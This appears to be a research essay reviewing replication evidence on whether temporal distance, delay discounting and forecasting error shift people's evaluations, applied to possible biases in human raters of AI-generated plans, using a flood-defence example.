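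The date may instead change what a particular action brings to mind. Someone who imagines washing clothes tomorrow may think of a full hamper, but think of nothing specific when imagining doing it next year. The average effect could then depend on the actions chosen, and this might also help explain why the effect was negative for Bar-Anan's 13 actions.

The data from Sánchez and colleagues look more like a general shift. For 20 of their 25 actions, people chose the abstract description more often when they imagined the distant date. For example, 79% of those who imagined next year described reading as "gaining knowledge", compared with 63% of those who imagined tomorrow. Picking an apple showed the opposite pattern, with 69% choosing the abstract description for next year and 78% for tomorrow. Sánchez and colleagues warn that results for single actions are noisy even with 485 people. The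 multilab study had six times as many participants, so it is more reliable on individual actions, and its results are less favorable to the theory.

If the effect depends on the action, we can't assume it applies to flood plans. A later date could make raters think more abstractly about a wetland and more concretely about a wall, or the reverse.

### An audit of twenty studies

A single experiment may not represent a large literature, so SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, examined 20 published studies chosen at random. The researchers repeated each study with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d below about 0.2.

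The replications had about 326 participants on average. A simple two-group experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.475 about 99 times in 100, so if the early average had been right, nearly all of the replications should have succeeded. If the true effect were 0.12, about one in five would succeed, or four in 20. A single success is a little below that but could easily happen by chance. The audit is therefore strong evidence against moderate effects but weak evidence about whether a very small one exists. It also sampled construal-level research as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about time in particular than the multilab study is.

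### The defenders' objections

Two commentaries on the multilab study appeared in the same journal in 2026. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and argues that the replication fell short of established research standards. Its specific objections concern inattentive participants, language, how the study created distance, and how it checked that distance. The published data are relevant to each objection.

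**Inattention.** In the temporal experiment, 632 of the 2,941 participants (21.5%) could not pick the date they had just read about from six options. If these people had shown no effect, removing them should have raised the estimate from 0.08 to about 0.10. It stayed at 0.08, although the interval widened slightly and included zero. About 83% of participants would have had to ignore the date for inattention to shrink an effect of 0.475 to 0.08.

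The objection still has some force because the question tested only whether people remembered the date. A person could remember "next year" and still click through the 19 actions without imagining any of them. Sánchez and colleagues had participants spend a minute imagining the date, and they did find a larger effect. But their check was easier to pass, so we can't tell from the two failure rates which group paid more attention.

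The laboratories used 15 languages. According to the commentary, some translations lost the intent of the original and some participants were not native speakers. The multilab team had used back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English to expose changes in meaning. If poor translations had ruined the experiment, the effect should have varied by language, and the team found no evidence that it did.

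That evidence is weaker than it may sound, because each laboratory contributed only about 37 people to the temporal experiment, which made its individual result very noisy. An estimated 8% of the variation between laboratories reflected real differences, but modest differences are hard to detect with that much noise. The team's prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new laboratory, runs from −0.13 to 0.29, so some laboratories could have had an effect as large as the one in California, and others a small reverse effect. Still, translation problems can't account for an average effect of 0.08 unless they affected most of the sample, and the United States supplied the largest share of the participants.

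**Weak or confusing distance.** Another objection in the commentary is that the multilab study's near and far conditions were confusing, weak or different in pleasantness as well as distance. For time, the study used the same contrast as the original experiment, tomorrow and next year. If that contrast is too weak to produce an effect, the original result becomes harder to explain. The objection about pleasantness is correct for social distance, but correcting for pleasantness leaves no effect of social distance and an effect of only 0.12 for time.

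According to the commentary, the study's manipulation checks did not check the actual manipulations, which is partly true. Participants answered questions such as how close "tomorrow" feels, but they rated a kind of distance used in an experiment they had not taken part in. The team did this so that the ratings would not depend on memory or earlier answers. The resulting difference of 0.98 shows that people regard next year as much further away than tomorrow, but not that they felt that distance while choosing descriptions of how to paint a room. The team also compared laboratories and found no sign that the effect was larger where the two dates felt further apart, but this comparison used the same ratings.

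The commentary's reanalysis of some of the multilab data and its new replication both show an effect of temporal distance. Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether it is large enough to matter. A new result would change the overall picture if it came from a large sample and the effect stayed well above 0.2.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, the other commentary, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it doesn't treat the results as a success or failure for the theory. It proposes organizing the theory's evidence so that other researchers can find, combine and reuse it. This might eventually help identify the conditions under which distance has an effect, but it doesn't change the estimate for the conditions that researchers have already tested.

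### Whether the form is the problem

The BIF can detect changes in how abstractly people think, which weakens another possible defense, that distance does make people think more abstractly but the BIF misses it. In the team's earlier tests, directly instructing people to think abstractly or concretely changed their BIF scores by d = 1.42. Moving the date from tomorrow to next year had about 6% of that effect.

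The form measures only whether people think of an action's purpose or its steps, while the theory also describes abstraction as thinking in broad categories and focusing on causes rather than effects. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The four measures that failed those tests are also a problem for the early literature, because the team had to reject 15 studies of temporal distance that relied on them.

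Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, measured reaction times as people sorted words by pressing one of two keys. Participants responded faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns, and words about the present shared a key with concrete ones, than when the pairing was reversed. The link was largely absent for words about the past, although the theory predicts it there too. The result suggests that people associate the future with abstraction, but a rater might make that association without thinking abstractly about a particular event.

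### A defensible range for the effect of time

For the difference between tomorrow and next year, a reasonable range for d is 0 to 0.2, with a best estimate of about 0.1. The multilab study supports the lower end because its interval starts just above zero and includes zero when inattentive participants are excluded. Bar-Anan's negative result is another reason not to rule out zero. At the upper end, the interval for the estimate corrected for pleasant wording stops at 0.19, and the average effect in the audit was also below about 0.2. The intervals from Sánchez and colleagues and from the multilab study overlap only between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a value slightly above 0.1 would fit both.

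The effect may still be near 0.3 for people who vividly imagine the date, as the students in California did. The early average of about 0.5 is no longer credible as a general figure.

At a d of 0.1, a random person thinking about next year would give more abstract answers than a random person thinking about tomorrow about 53% of the time. On the 19-item form, the average difference would be less than half an item. Premise 1 may therefore be true, but only in a weak form. The range comes from students describing everyday actions, and none of the large tests compared one year with fifteen or asked people to read a plan. In the older meta-analysis, wider gaps seemed to produce larger effects, so the effect for the flood plans could lie outside the range.

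With an effect this small, distance can change raters' judgments only slightly by making them think more abstractly. Suppose a later date raises abstraction by 0.1 standard deviations. Even if each standard deviation of abstraction shifted a rater's evaluation by a full standard deviation, which would be an extremely strong link, the date would shift the evaluation by only 0.1 standard deviations through abstraction. Random error in the BIF could make the true change in abstraction somewhat larger than the measured one. If half of the variation in scores were error, a measured effect of 0.1 would correspond to a true effect of about 0.14. Yet Soderberg and colleagues found medium-sized effects on evaluations, predictions and behavior. Either those estimates are inflated as well, or distance changes people's judgments in a way that has little to do with abstraction.

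## Whether distance changes how people evaluate options

Reward models learn from raters' evaluations, regardless of how abstractly the raters were thinking. Experiments on evaluation are therefore more relevant to feedback on AI plans than questionnaires about locking doors. A later date could also change people's preferences for reasons unrelated to abstraction, for example by making drawbacks feel less serious, and a reward model would still learn the changed preferences. Psychologists have looked for such changes in studies of coursework, moral judgments, first impressions, advice and opinions about public policy.

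### Choosing between a good option and an easy one

The choice between a better wetland and an easier wall has the same structure as the choices in experiments that Liberman and Trope published in 1998. In the most realistic experiment, students in an introductory social psychology class at Tel Aviv University chose one assignment to start immediately and another to start nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. The topics were either interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. The readings were either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder. According to Trope and Liberman, students gave up interest for ease when they chose the immediate assignment and did the opposite when they chose the later one.

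The students had a week for each assignment, but they probably knew more about their other deadlines in the near week than about those nine weeks away. Choosing an easy assignment for a crowded week makes sense whether or not people think about it concretely. Raters of flood plans don't have this motive, because they won't be collecting the forty signatures themselves.

In another study from the 1998 paper, people estimated how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, paid work and watching television. They planned 67.5 hours for the following week and 81.5 hours for a week one year later. For the following week, people who planned more academic hours planned fewer hours for other activities (r = −0.42). For the distant week, this trade-off disappeared (r = 0.09). With about 65 people in each group, the difference between the correlations is unlikely to be due to chance.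 Raters evaluating a plan for a town could make a similar mistake if they judged the wetland as though the council had no other work that year.

Later experiments extended the idea to gambles. People bid on 20 gambles that they would play either the same day or two months later. They bid most for a good chance of a small prize when they would play that day, but most for a small chance of a large prize when they would play in two months. Trope and Liberman class the size of the prize as desirability and the odds as feasibility. If the same thing happens with plans, raters will be more willing to support a plan with a small chance of a large benefit when the benefit comes later.

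There is little independent evidence on these choices. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of the 1998 paper, *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions*, in its online record and marks it as failed. That replication is the multilab study, which repeated the questionnaire about everyday actions but none of the choices. The evidence for the result most relevant to the flood plans therefore comes largely from the original researchers. Since 19 of the 20 studies in the random audit failed to replicate, the true effect is probably much smaller than the early experiments suggested.

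### Moral judgments of near and distant acts

In 2008, Eyal, Liberman and Trope applied the theory to moral judgment. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract and extenuating circumstances are concrete, so distance should lead people to give more weight to the principles and less to the circumstances. Participants read about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, and imagined them happening the next day or the next year. They judged the distant acts more harshly. In another experiment, good deeds with a compromising detail, such as a fashion company's gift to the poor that also raised its sales, seemed more virtuous to people when the deeds were distant.

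The experiment on offensive acts had only 58 participants. When Gong and Medin repeated it with 36 Americans in 2012, participants judged the near acts more harshly, the opposite of the original result. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, then repeated several of the experiments in Belgrade and pooled their data with the earlier laboratories' data. The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, with positive numbers for results in the direction the theory predicts.

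| What differed between groups | What people judged | Belgrade | All laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: tomorrow or next year | Wrongness of bad acts | −0.06 (116 people) | −0.07 (210 people) |
| Date: tomorrow or next year | Virtue of good acts | −0.26 (84 people) | 0.06 (131 people) |
| Viewpoint: one's own or another person's | Wrongness of bad acts | 0.62 (105 people) | 0.62 (145 people) |
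| Mindset: concrete or abstract | Wrongness of bad acts | −0.68 (48 people) | −0.34 (163 people) |

The date had no consistent effect. The first Belgrade experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger, so it can't rule out a small one alone. For all 210 people, the 95% interval runs from −0.32 to 0.19, which is consistent with a small effect in the predicted direction but not a moderate one. However, results from the three laboratories differed more than chance would easily explain, so the pooled average may combine groups that really differ.

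The result for social distance seems to support the theory, but students in the distant condition judged the acts from the viewpoint of a specific person they knew, and they may simply have thought that person was stricter than themselves. An AI developer normally wants a rater's own judgment, so the result is weak evidence about raters.

The last row fits premise 2 least well. Žeželj and Jokić first had students list either how to stay healthy, which was meant to make them think concretely, or why, which was meant to make them think abstractly. The abstract group was expected to judge the offensive acts more harshly but judged them more leniently. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, consider this reversal fairly robust because three research groups in different countries found it.

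Eyal, Liberman and Trope offered an explanation for the reversal in the same exchange. They had 83 students read the stories, and some considered either why or how the characters had acted. Those who considered why reported thinking more about the circumstances and less about the violated principle. This matched their prediction, although they had arrived at the explanation only after other laboratories found the reversal. The reversal suggests that even if distance makes raters think abstractly, we can't be sure which way their evaluations will move. A rater who asks why the wetland needs forty consents may think about the landowners instead of the safer town.

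Eyal and her colleagues also accepted that the date had no consistent effect, and suggested that social distance may draw more attention to values such as purity and authority. Gong and Medin point out that none of the experiments on dates tested whether the date changed how abstractly people thought about the stories. The participants read a short text and scored it, as people do when they rate AI plans. But taboo acts provoke an immediate reaction that a plan for a flood wall does not, and this may weaken the date's effect.

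### Impressions of people and short stories

*An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation* (McCarthy et al., 2018) tested temporal distance with a much larger sample. Participants read that a student was intelligent, skillful, industrious, determined, practical, cautious and either "warm" or "cold". Some read that the student currently attended their university, and others that the student had attended it ten years earlier. All participants rated how sociable, generous, likable and agreeable the student seemed. If distance leads people to form a single overall impression, "warm" or "cold" should affect their ratings more when the student is from ten years ago.

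At the largest site, Northern Illinois University, the word "warm" raised the average rating by 0.64 points on a five-point scale for the current student and by 0.74 points for the former one. Across all eight sites and 1,069 participants, the effect of distance was d = 0.10 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.22). The original study, with about 100 participants, found d = 0.41. McCarthy, who also led that study, couldn't remember whether the team had stopped collecting data once the result looked good, which would have inflated the effect.

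Adding the original result raises the average to 0.13, and the interval no longer includes zero. The eight new sites alone give a better estimate, because publication bias may have inflated the original result. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real and small. Like people rating AI plans, their participants scored something from a short description, but the distance was in the past and they had no outcome to forecast.

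Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment on social distance that is closer to rating AI outputs. Participants evaluated short stories of varying quality by writers who took either the same courses as they did or different ones. They also learned how able each writer was in an irrelevant area. The quality of the writing affected their evaluations more when the writer was socially distant, while the irrelevant ability affected their evaluations more when the writer was close. If the result is sound, distance helped people focus on what they were supposed to judge, so a distance effect on raters could be an improvement.

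### Support for policies that start later

Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, studied things people feel they should do but don't want to, such as using less gasoline or saving more money. In four experiments covering donations, public policy and self-improvement, people were more likely to choose what they thought they should do when the choice would take effect in the distant future. Rogers and Bazerman attributed part of this effect to more abstract thinking. In the policy experiment, as described in the blog post *Beware Commitment*, half of the participants heard that a program would start as soon as possible, and half that it would start in the distant future, for example in two years. Support was greater among those who heard the later date.

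Of these tasks, this one is the closest in subject to rating a flood plan, because people read a proposal for public action and said how strongly they supported it. But they may have expected to bear the burden themselves. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) note that people often turn down farsighted activities when invited to start at once, because the immediate burdens seem large compared with the distant benefits. A rater in another country won't pay a town's taxes or lose a field to its wetland, so a later start wouldn't spare that rater anything.

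A delay can also make a policy better. If a gas tax starts in two years, drivers have time to buy a different car and the government has time to prepare. People who prefer the later version may be responding to these advantages, in which case the experiment changed more than the date. The flood plans have the same problem unless both versions state how much preparation time the town has and how the costs will be distributed.

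Some field evidence supports this. Conner's *Help People Do the Right Thing* reports work by the economist Anna Breman on a nonprofit's regular donors. They increased their gifts more when asked to start paying the higher amount in the future than when asked to start immediately. The donors were committing real money, which makes the result more convincing than a questionnaire, but they were deciding about their own spending.

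Online reviews are judgments of quality and often have dates, but even a clear difference between early and late reviews would not isolate the effect of distance, because customers decide when to write. Someone who reviews a hotel six months after a stay may differ from someone who reviews it that evening, and will have forgotten more. The difference would also concern memories of the past instead of expectations about the future.

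### Raters as advisers

Like an adviser, a rater who compares flood plans judges what someone else should do without having to live with the result. In *Idealistic advice and pragmatic choice*, Danziger, Montal and Barkan (2012) found in six studies that people's advice is more idealistic than their own choices. They argue that an adviser is psychologically further from the problem and so thinks about it more abstractly. One of the studies suggested that advisers don't spontaneously consider what they would choose for themselves. Two others found this difference between advice and choice in real decisions with consequences.

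*Desirability or Feasibility* (2012) proposes that people who decide for others focus more on desirability than people who decide for themselves. *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others* reports the same pattern in four studies of how people predict others' preferences and choose for them. This pattern suggests that raters would favor the wetland more than the town's own residents would.

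This lean would affect the next-year and fifteen-year versions of the request alike, so it is not a distance effect, and a test that only compares the two dates would miss it. It could still matter more than the date. A developer who found no difference between the two versions could wrongly conclude that the raters' judgments matched those of the people who would live with the plan.

However, in *Advice versus choice*, Dana and Cain review several psychological influences on advice and conclude that advisers with no financial motive tend to give overly cautious advice. A cautious adviser might choose the wall because it doesn't depend on forty people saying yes. The two conclusions can both be right if people give idealistic advice when principle competes with convenience, and cautious advice when a big gain competes with a safe one. The choice between the wetland and the wall involves both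 conflicts, so we can't predict from this research which way raters would lean.

The abstraction explanation is also doubtful. In the multilab study, social distance had no effect on abstraction once the researchers corrected for pleasant wording. Advisers may instead differ from choosers because they don't have to live with the downsides of the choice, or because they want to give advice that sounds respectable.

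### Whether strangers are less sensitive to the date

Most raters live far from the town, and this might make them less sensitive to a later date. Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) argued, with support from a series of experiments, that once something is distant in one way, further distance of any kind has less effect. If they are right, studies of people judging events in their own lives would overstate how much a date affects raters who are strangers to the town.

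Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, repeated three of their experimental designs in the Netherlands. The near condition involved either the participants themselves or Tilburg, where they studied. The far condition involved Groningen, about 270 kilometers away by road.

| What people judged | Original result | Trautmann's result |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing an unlikely large prize over a likelier small one | 17% near, 40% far (60 people) | 28% near, 25% far (174 people) |
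| Expected fare for a taxi ride of a stated length | $26.94 near, $21.32 far (142 people) | €9.28 near, €10.59 far (75 people); €9.59 near, €10.21 far (164 people) |
| How long two years feels, from 1 to 7 | Longer when near (49 people) | 3.33 near, 3.06 far (102 people) |

Maglio and colleagues predicted that the far group would be less deterred by low odds, expect a cheaper taxi ride and feel that two years was a shorter time. Only the result for the two years went in the predicted direction, and it was small enough to be due to chance. Trautmann's samples were larger than the originals, except in the first taxi experiment. We therefore have no good reason to assume that living far away makes raters less sensitive to the date.

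The first row also tests whether people choose differently when advising someone else. People in the near condition chose an investment for their own savings, while people in the far condition advised an acquaintance. If advisers cared more about desirability and less about feasibility, more of them should have picked the large but unlikely prize, but the shares in the two conditions were almost equal. With 174 people, the uncertainty on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so advisers could still favor the large prize modestly more than people choosing for themselves.

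Trautmann also argues that the theory is hard to test, because researchers who find no effect can always say that their distant condition wasn't distant enough. Testing it with probability is even harder, because a 10% chance of winning is also a 90% chance of losing, and the theory doesn't specify whether people should treat such a gamble as distant or near. Trautmann proposes that researchers agree on a way to check whether an experiment changed how abstractly people thought, so that they would know beforehand which results count against the theory.

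### Comparing two plans side by side

In most of the experiments on dates, each person saw only one date, whereas raters usually see two outputs written for the same request. Both flood plans, for example, have the same start date. If a later date makes people more favorable toward any plan, both scores rise equally and the choice between them stays the same. The choice could change if the plans pay off at different times. If the wall would be ready next year and the wetland in fifteen years, a general preference for later projects would help the wetland.

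Seeing two options together also affects which features people can judge. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one in good condition ($24 against $20). People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries ($27 against $19). People can easily see that a torn cover is a defect, but they find it hard to judge whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary for comparison.

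For the flood plans, the number of homes protected may be like the number of entries, and the forty consents like the torn cover. A rater who sees only the wetland plan notices the consents but can't easily tell whether its protection is good. Seeing the wall as well makes it obvious that the wetland plan protects more homes. Raters of the next-year version would then already give desirability a lot of weight, so a later date would increase that weight less. Comparison could also make raters of the fifteen-year version notice consents they might otherwise overlook, because the wall needs none. In both cases, the two groups' judgments would be closer together, so the distance effect would be smaller.

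Comparison can also make a small shift easier to detect. Some raters score everything higher than others do, which adds noise when different people score each plan but cancels out when one person compares both. Suppose raters' general generosity varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each plan's score also varies independently by 1 point. A single score then has a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the weight on desirability rises from 50% to 60%, the wetland gains 0.4 points, an effect of d = 0.22, and the wall loses 0.2, an effect of 0.11. The wetland's lead therefore grows by 0.6 points. When one person rates both plans, the standard deviation of that lead is only 1.4, so the effect is d = 0.42 and the share of raters who prefer the wetland rises from 50% to about 66%.

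These numbers are invented, but the cancellation applies whenever raters differ in generosity. Comparison can shrink or magnify the distance effect, depending on whether it changes raters' weights by more than it reduces the noise. Hsee's experiment didn't vary the date, so it can't show which happens. The Tel Aviv students chose among several assignments and still favored interest more for the later one, so if that result holds up, comparison doesn't always remove the effect.

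### How a tiny change in abstraction could have large consequences

The best-measured effect of temporal distance on an evaluation is the 0.10 that McCarthy and colleagues found for impressions. The combined data on moral judgment are compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect. A preference for desirable options at a later date is still plausible, but it hasn't had an independent test as strong as the one on impressions. Greater support for later policies is also plausible, though delayed costs could easily explain it. The findings on advice are about who is judging, so they aren't evidence of how a later date affects evaluations.

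Calderon and colleagues end their multilab study by asking how such small effects on abstraction could produce the large downstream effects reported in the literature. If a later date raises abstraction by 0.1 standard deviations, that increase can shift evaluations by at most about 0.1. McCarthy's original effect of 0.41 is about four times that limit, and even the replicated effect of 0.10 would require a perfect link between abstraction and evaluation. A more realistic link of 0.3 would produce an effect of only 0.03.

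Most of the large downstream effects were probably never that large. The effect on impressions fell to a quarter of its original size, and the effect of the date on moral judgments disappeared in Belgrade. Trautmann could not reproduce any of the significant results he retested. Publication bias would produce this pattern.

Some effects may be real but have another cause. Delayed costs could explain the results for policies and donations, and busy schedules could explain the students' assignments. Gong and Medin cite research suggesting that distance affects emotions differently from abstract thinking. Alternatively, the BIF may miss the kind of abstraction that matters. A later date might change how much people care about the forty consents without changing how they describe locking a door. To test this, researchers would need to measure people's thoughts about the plan and their evaluation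 of it in the same experiment.

For now, an effect of about 0.1 on the wetland's lead is a reasonable guess. If raters split evenly on the next-year version, about 54% would choose the wetland in the fifteen-year version. An effect of 0.2 would raise this to about 58%. The shift could be larger if dates have an unusually strong effect on how people weigh a good result against an easy one, but the large replications did not test that choice.

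## How discounting and forecasting errors affect judgments of delayed outcomes

Temporal distance could distort raters' judgments through delay discounting or poor forecasting, even if it doesn't make people think more abstractly. Discounting has held up far better in large studies than the effect of distance on abstract thinking.

### How discounting changes a choice

Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting, in which a benefit loses the same share of its value with every year of delay. If A is the size of the benefit, D is the delay in years and δ is the share of value that survives each year, the benefit's present value V is:

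V = A × δ^D

The hyperbolic model, which *The Effect of Social Distance on Intertemporal Choice of Reward Processing* attributes to Mazur, often fits people's choices better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here a higher k means more impatience and so a steeper discount. If k is 0.25 per year, the first year of delay removes 20% of a benefit's value, while the eleventh removes about 7% of what is left.

Suppose the wall would give the town a benefit worth 60 points after one year, and the wetland a benefit worth 100 points after five. A hyperbolic rater with a k of 0.25 values the wall at 60/1.25, or 48, and the wetland at 100/2.25, or about 44, and so prefers the wall. If the council postpones both projects by ten years, the rater values the wall at 60/3.75, or 16, and the wetland at 100/4.75, or about 21. The rater now prefers the wetland, although the benefits and the four-year gap between them are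 the same. The table adds an exponential rater for whom benefits lose 15% of their value each year.

| Rater | When the benefits arrive | Wall | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | After 1 and 5 years | 48 | 44 |
| Hyperbolic | After 11 and 15 years | 16 | 21 |
| Exponential | After 1 and 5 years | 51 | 44 |
| Exponential | After 11 and 15 years | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The exponential rater never switches preference, because postponing both plans by ten years multiplies their values by the same number. The hyperbolic rater values both plans at 40 if they are postponed by one year, and prefers the wetland if they are postponed any longer.

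We would also expect raters to move toward the wetland plan if postponing both plans made them think more abstractly. A developer who saw that move therefore couldn't tell whether more abstract thinking had caused it.

Discounting applies to losses too. If the wetland meant a loss of 60 points today and a gain of 100 in five years, the hyperbolic rater would see a net loss of about 16 points. If both came ten years later, the same rater would see a net gain of about 4. This may be one reason people support policies with a delayed start. *A tragedy of the horizons* found that support for carbon taxes was highest when people could commit to a tax that began a few years later. People also preferred a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 to one of halving emissions by 2030. Discounting, which the researchers measured separately, accounted for a large part of these preferences.

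### How well discounting replicates

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 then saw delayed offers of $600 and $750, while those who chose to wait saw smaller delayed offers. People in other countries saw amounts adjusted to local incomes. Each person received a score based on all their choices, from 0 (always patient) to 19 (never patient).

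Discounting appeared in every country. The average score was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Scores varied much more between individuals than between countries, with nationality explaining at most 20% of the variation. The choices were hypothetical, though Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that such choices resemble real ones.

The reversal in the flood example is less common than discounting. The study counted people as showing present bias if they preferred $500 now to $550 in a year but preferred $550 in two years to $500 in one. Well under 40% of participants did this.

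A third model, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic, treats present bias as a one-time penalty. Any delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor β, and the value then falls exponentially as the delay grows. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for money still shows present bias after a correction for selective reporting, whereas a similar correction brought the estimated effect of distance on abstraction close to zero.

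Present bias should matter little for the flood plans, however. The β penalty applies equally to a benefit that arrives next year and one that arrives in fifteen years, so it cancels out when a rater compares them. For the same reason, the quasi-hyperbolic model predicts no reversal when the council postpones two benefits that were already in the future. The evidence for reversals comes mainly from choices in which one option is available immediately, and raters of long-run plans rarely face such a choice.

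Part of the hyperbolic pattern may come from the difficulty of the calculation rather than from how people value time. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, gave people tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and found nearly the same pattern. The pattern was also stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or chose inconsistently. People who find the calculation hard may not adjust enough for the length of the delay, so they discount a one-year delay too much and a fifteen-year delay too little. A two-hundred-page flood plan is much harder to evaluate than a choice between two sums of money, so raters could show the same insensitivity to the length of a delay without being especially impatient.

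### Whether people discount less for others

People in these experiments usually chose for themselves, whereas raters judge benefits that will go to someone else. Studies of choices made for others have had mixed results. *(Im)patience by Proxy* (de Oliveira, 2020) reviews several in which people were more patient when choosing money for others or for a charity, and two that found no difference for spouses or strangers. In another study, by Kölle and Wenner, people who scheduled work for someone else showed less present bias but no reliable difference in ordinary discounting.

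De Oliveira's own experiment found that people chose less patiently for others than for themselves. Students divided an hour of tedious typing between that day and a session six weeks later, both for themselves and for someone else. When they knew nothing about the other person's preferences, they gave that person about two minutes less work on the first day than they gave themselves, leaving more for the later session. The difference was no longer clear among students who knew their friends' self-reported patience. The students seem to have tried to choose what the other person wanted but underestimated that person's patience. A rater could make the same mistake about a town by assuming that its residents want quick results.

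Random error makes these studies harder to interpret. If people choose more carelessly for strangers than for themselves, the share who pick each option for strangers moves toward 50%. That shift looks like greater patience if most people would pick the earlier reward for themselves, and like greater impatience if most would pick the later one.

Experiments on public policy are closer to the flood plans. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to make eight choices, each between two policies that would save lives. The policies varied at random in cost, policy area, number of lives saved and timing, which was described either as the number of years before the benefits arrived or as whether they would arrive within the respondent's lifetime. These choices are similar to the pairwise comparisons that developers collect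 from raters, except that each policy description was only a short paragraph.

People preferred earlier benefits. Respondents aged 55 and over were 10 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that brought benefits in 10 years than one that took 30 years, and 32 points more likely to choose it than one that took 100. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain this, because support showed no extra drop once the benefits fell outside a respondent's own lifetime. The preference also didn't vary much with political views or concern for people far away.

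People cared more about the number of lives saved than the date, and much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their lifetimes. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* also found only a slight preference for more immediate rewards in a similar experiment. Raters will therefore probably discount a town's delayed benefits, but usually not enough to reject a far better plan.

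### When discounting is really doubt

People may prefer an earlier benefit because they don't believe the later one will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, describe an experiment on a reform of Social Security, the American public pension system. The reform would immediately raise taxes and trim benefits to prevent a funding crisis later. Some participants read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others read forty. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among those who read the five-year version.

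That gap shrank when the researchers told people that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out. The gap appeared only among people with little trust in government. Their original article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), found little sign that impatience was a significant cause. The yearly cost seems to have been the same in both versions, so people in the forty-year version would also have paid for longer before they saw any benefit. This may account for part of the gap, although it doesn't explain why the gap depended on trust.

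*Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard measures of patience often mix attitudes toward time with attitudes toward risk. Barnfield's policies had an expected number of lives saved but no stated probability of success, so some of the preference for early benefits could reflect doubt that later ones would arrive. Similarly, a rater who marks down the wetland because councils often abandon fifteen-year projects is making a forecast, which may be correct, rather than expressing a preference for earlier benefits.

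### How forecasts get worse with distance

Few researchers have tested forecasts over a decade or more, partly because they have to wait for the results. Many old forecasts are also hard to score because they are too vague or depend on data that nobody kept. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which is precise enough to check. A plan that promises "a safer, greener town by 2041" is too vague to score.

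Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analyzed forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years that people had made in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. They estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the second group also estimated how likely borders were to change. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

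Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasting error grew with the horizon for both nuclear weapons and borders. The average error score rose by about 0.002 per extra year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, or by 0.04 and 0.10 over the twenty years between the shortest and longest forecasts. Specialists were more accurate than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but no better on borders.

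Some of this increase is automatic. Few borders change within five years, so a forecast of no change is nearly always right. Over 25 years, 23% of the borders in the study changed, which made the outcomes harder to predict. Someone who knew that figure in advance and answered 23% to every question would have scored about 0.17. The forecasters averaged about 0.15 without knowing it, so they still had some skill at 25 years.

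The forecasters could also still rank cases by risk. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same forecasts, reports how often they gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, which would be 50% by chance. On nuclear weapons, the figure at 25 years was 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists. On borders, it was 86% even at five years and never fell below 75%.

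Raters of flood plans may not do as well as these forecasters, who were well educated in politics. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. Flood risk may change slowly, but council budgets and landowners' views can change in a season. However, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, which is similar to a rater's pace.

### Overconfidence about distant events

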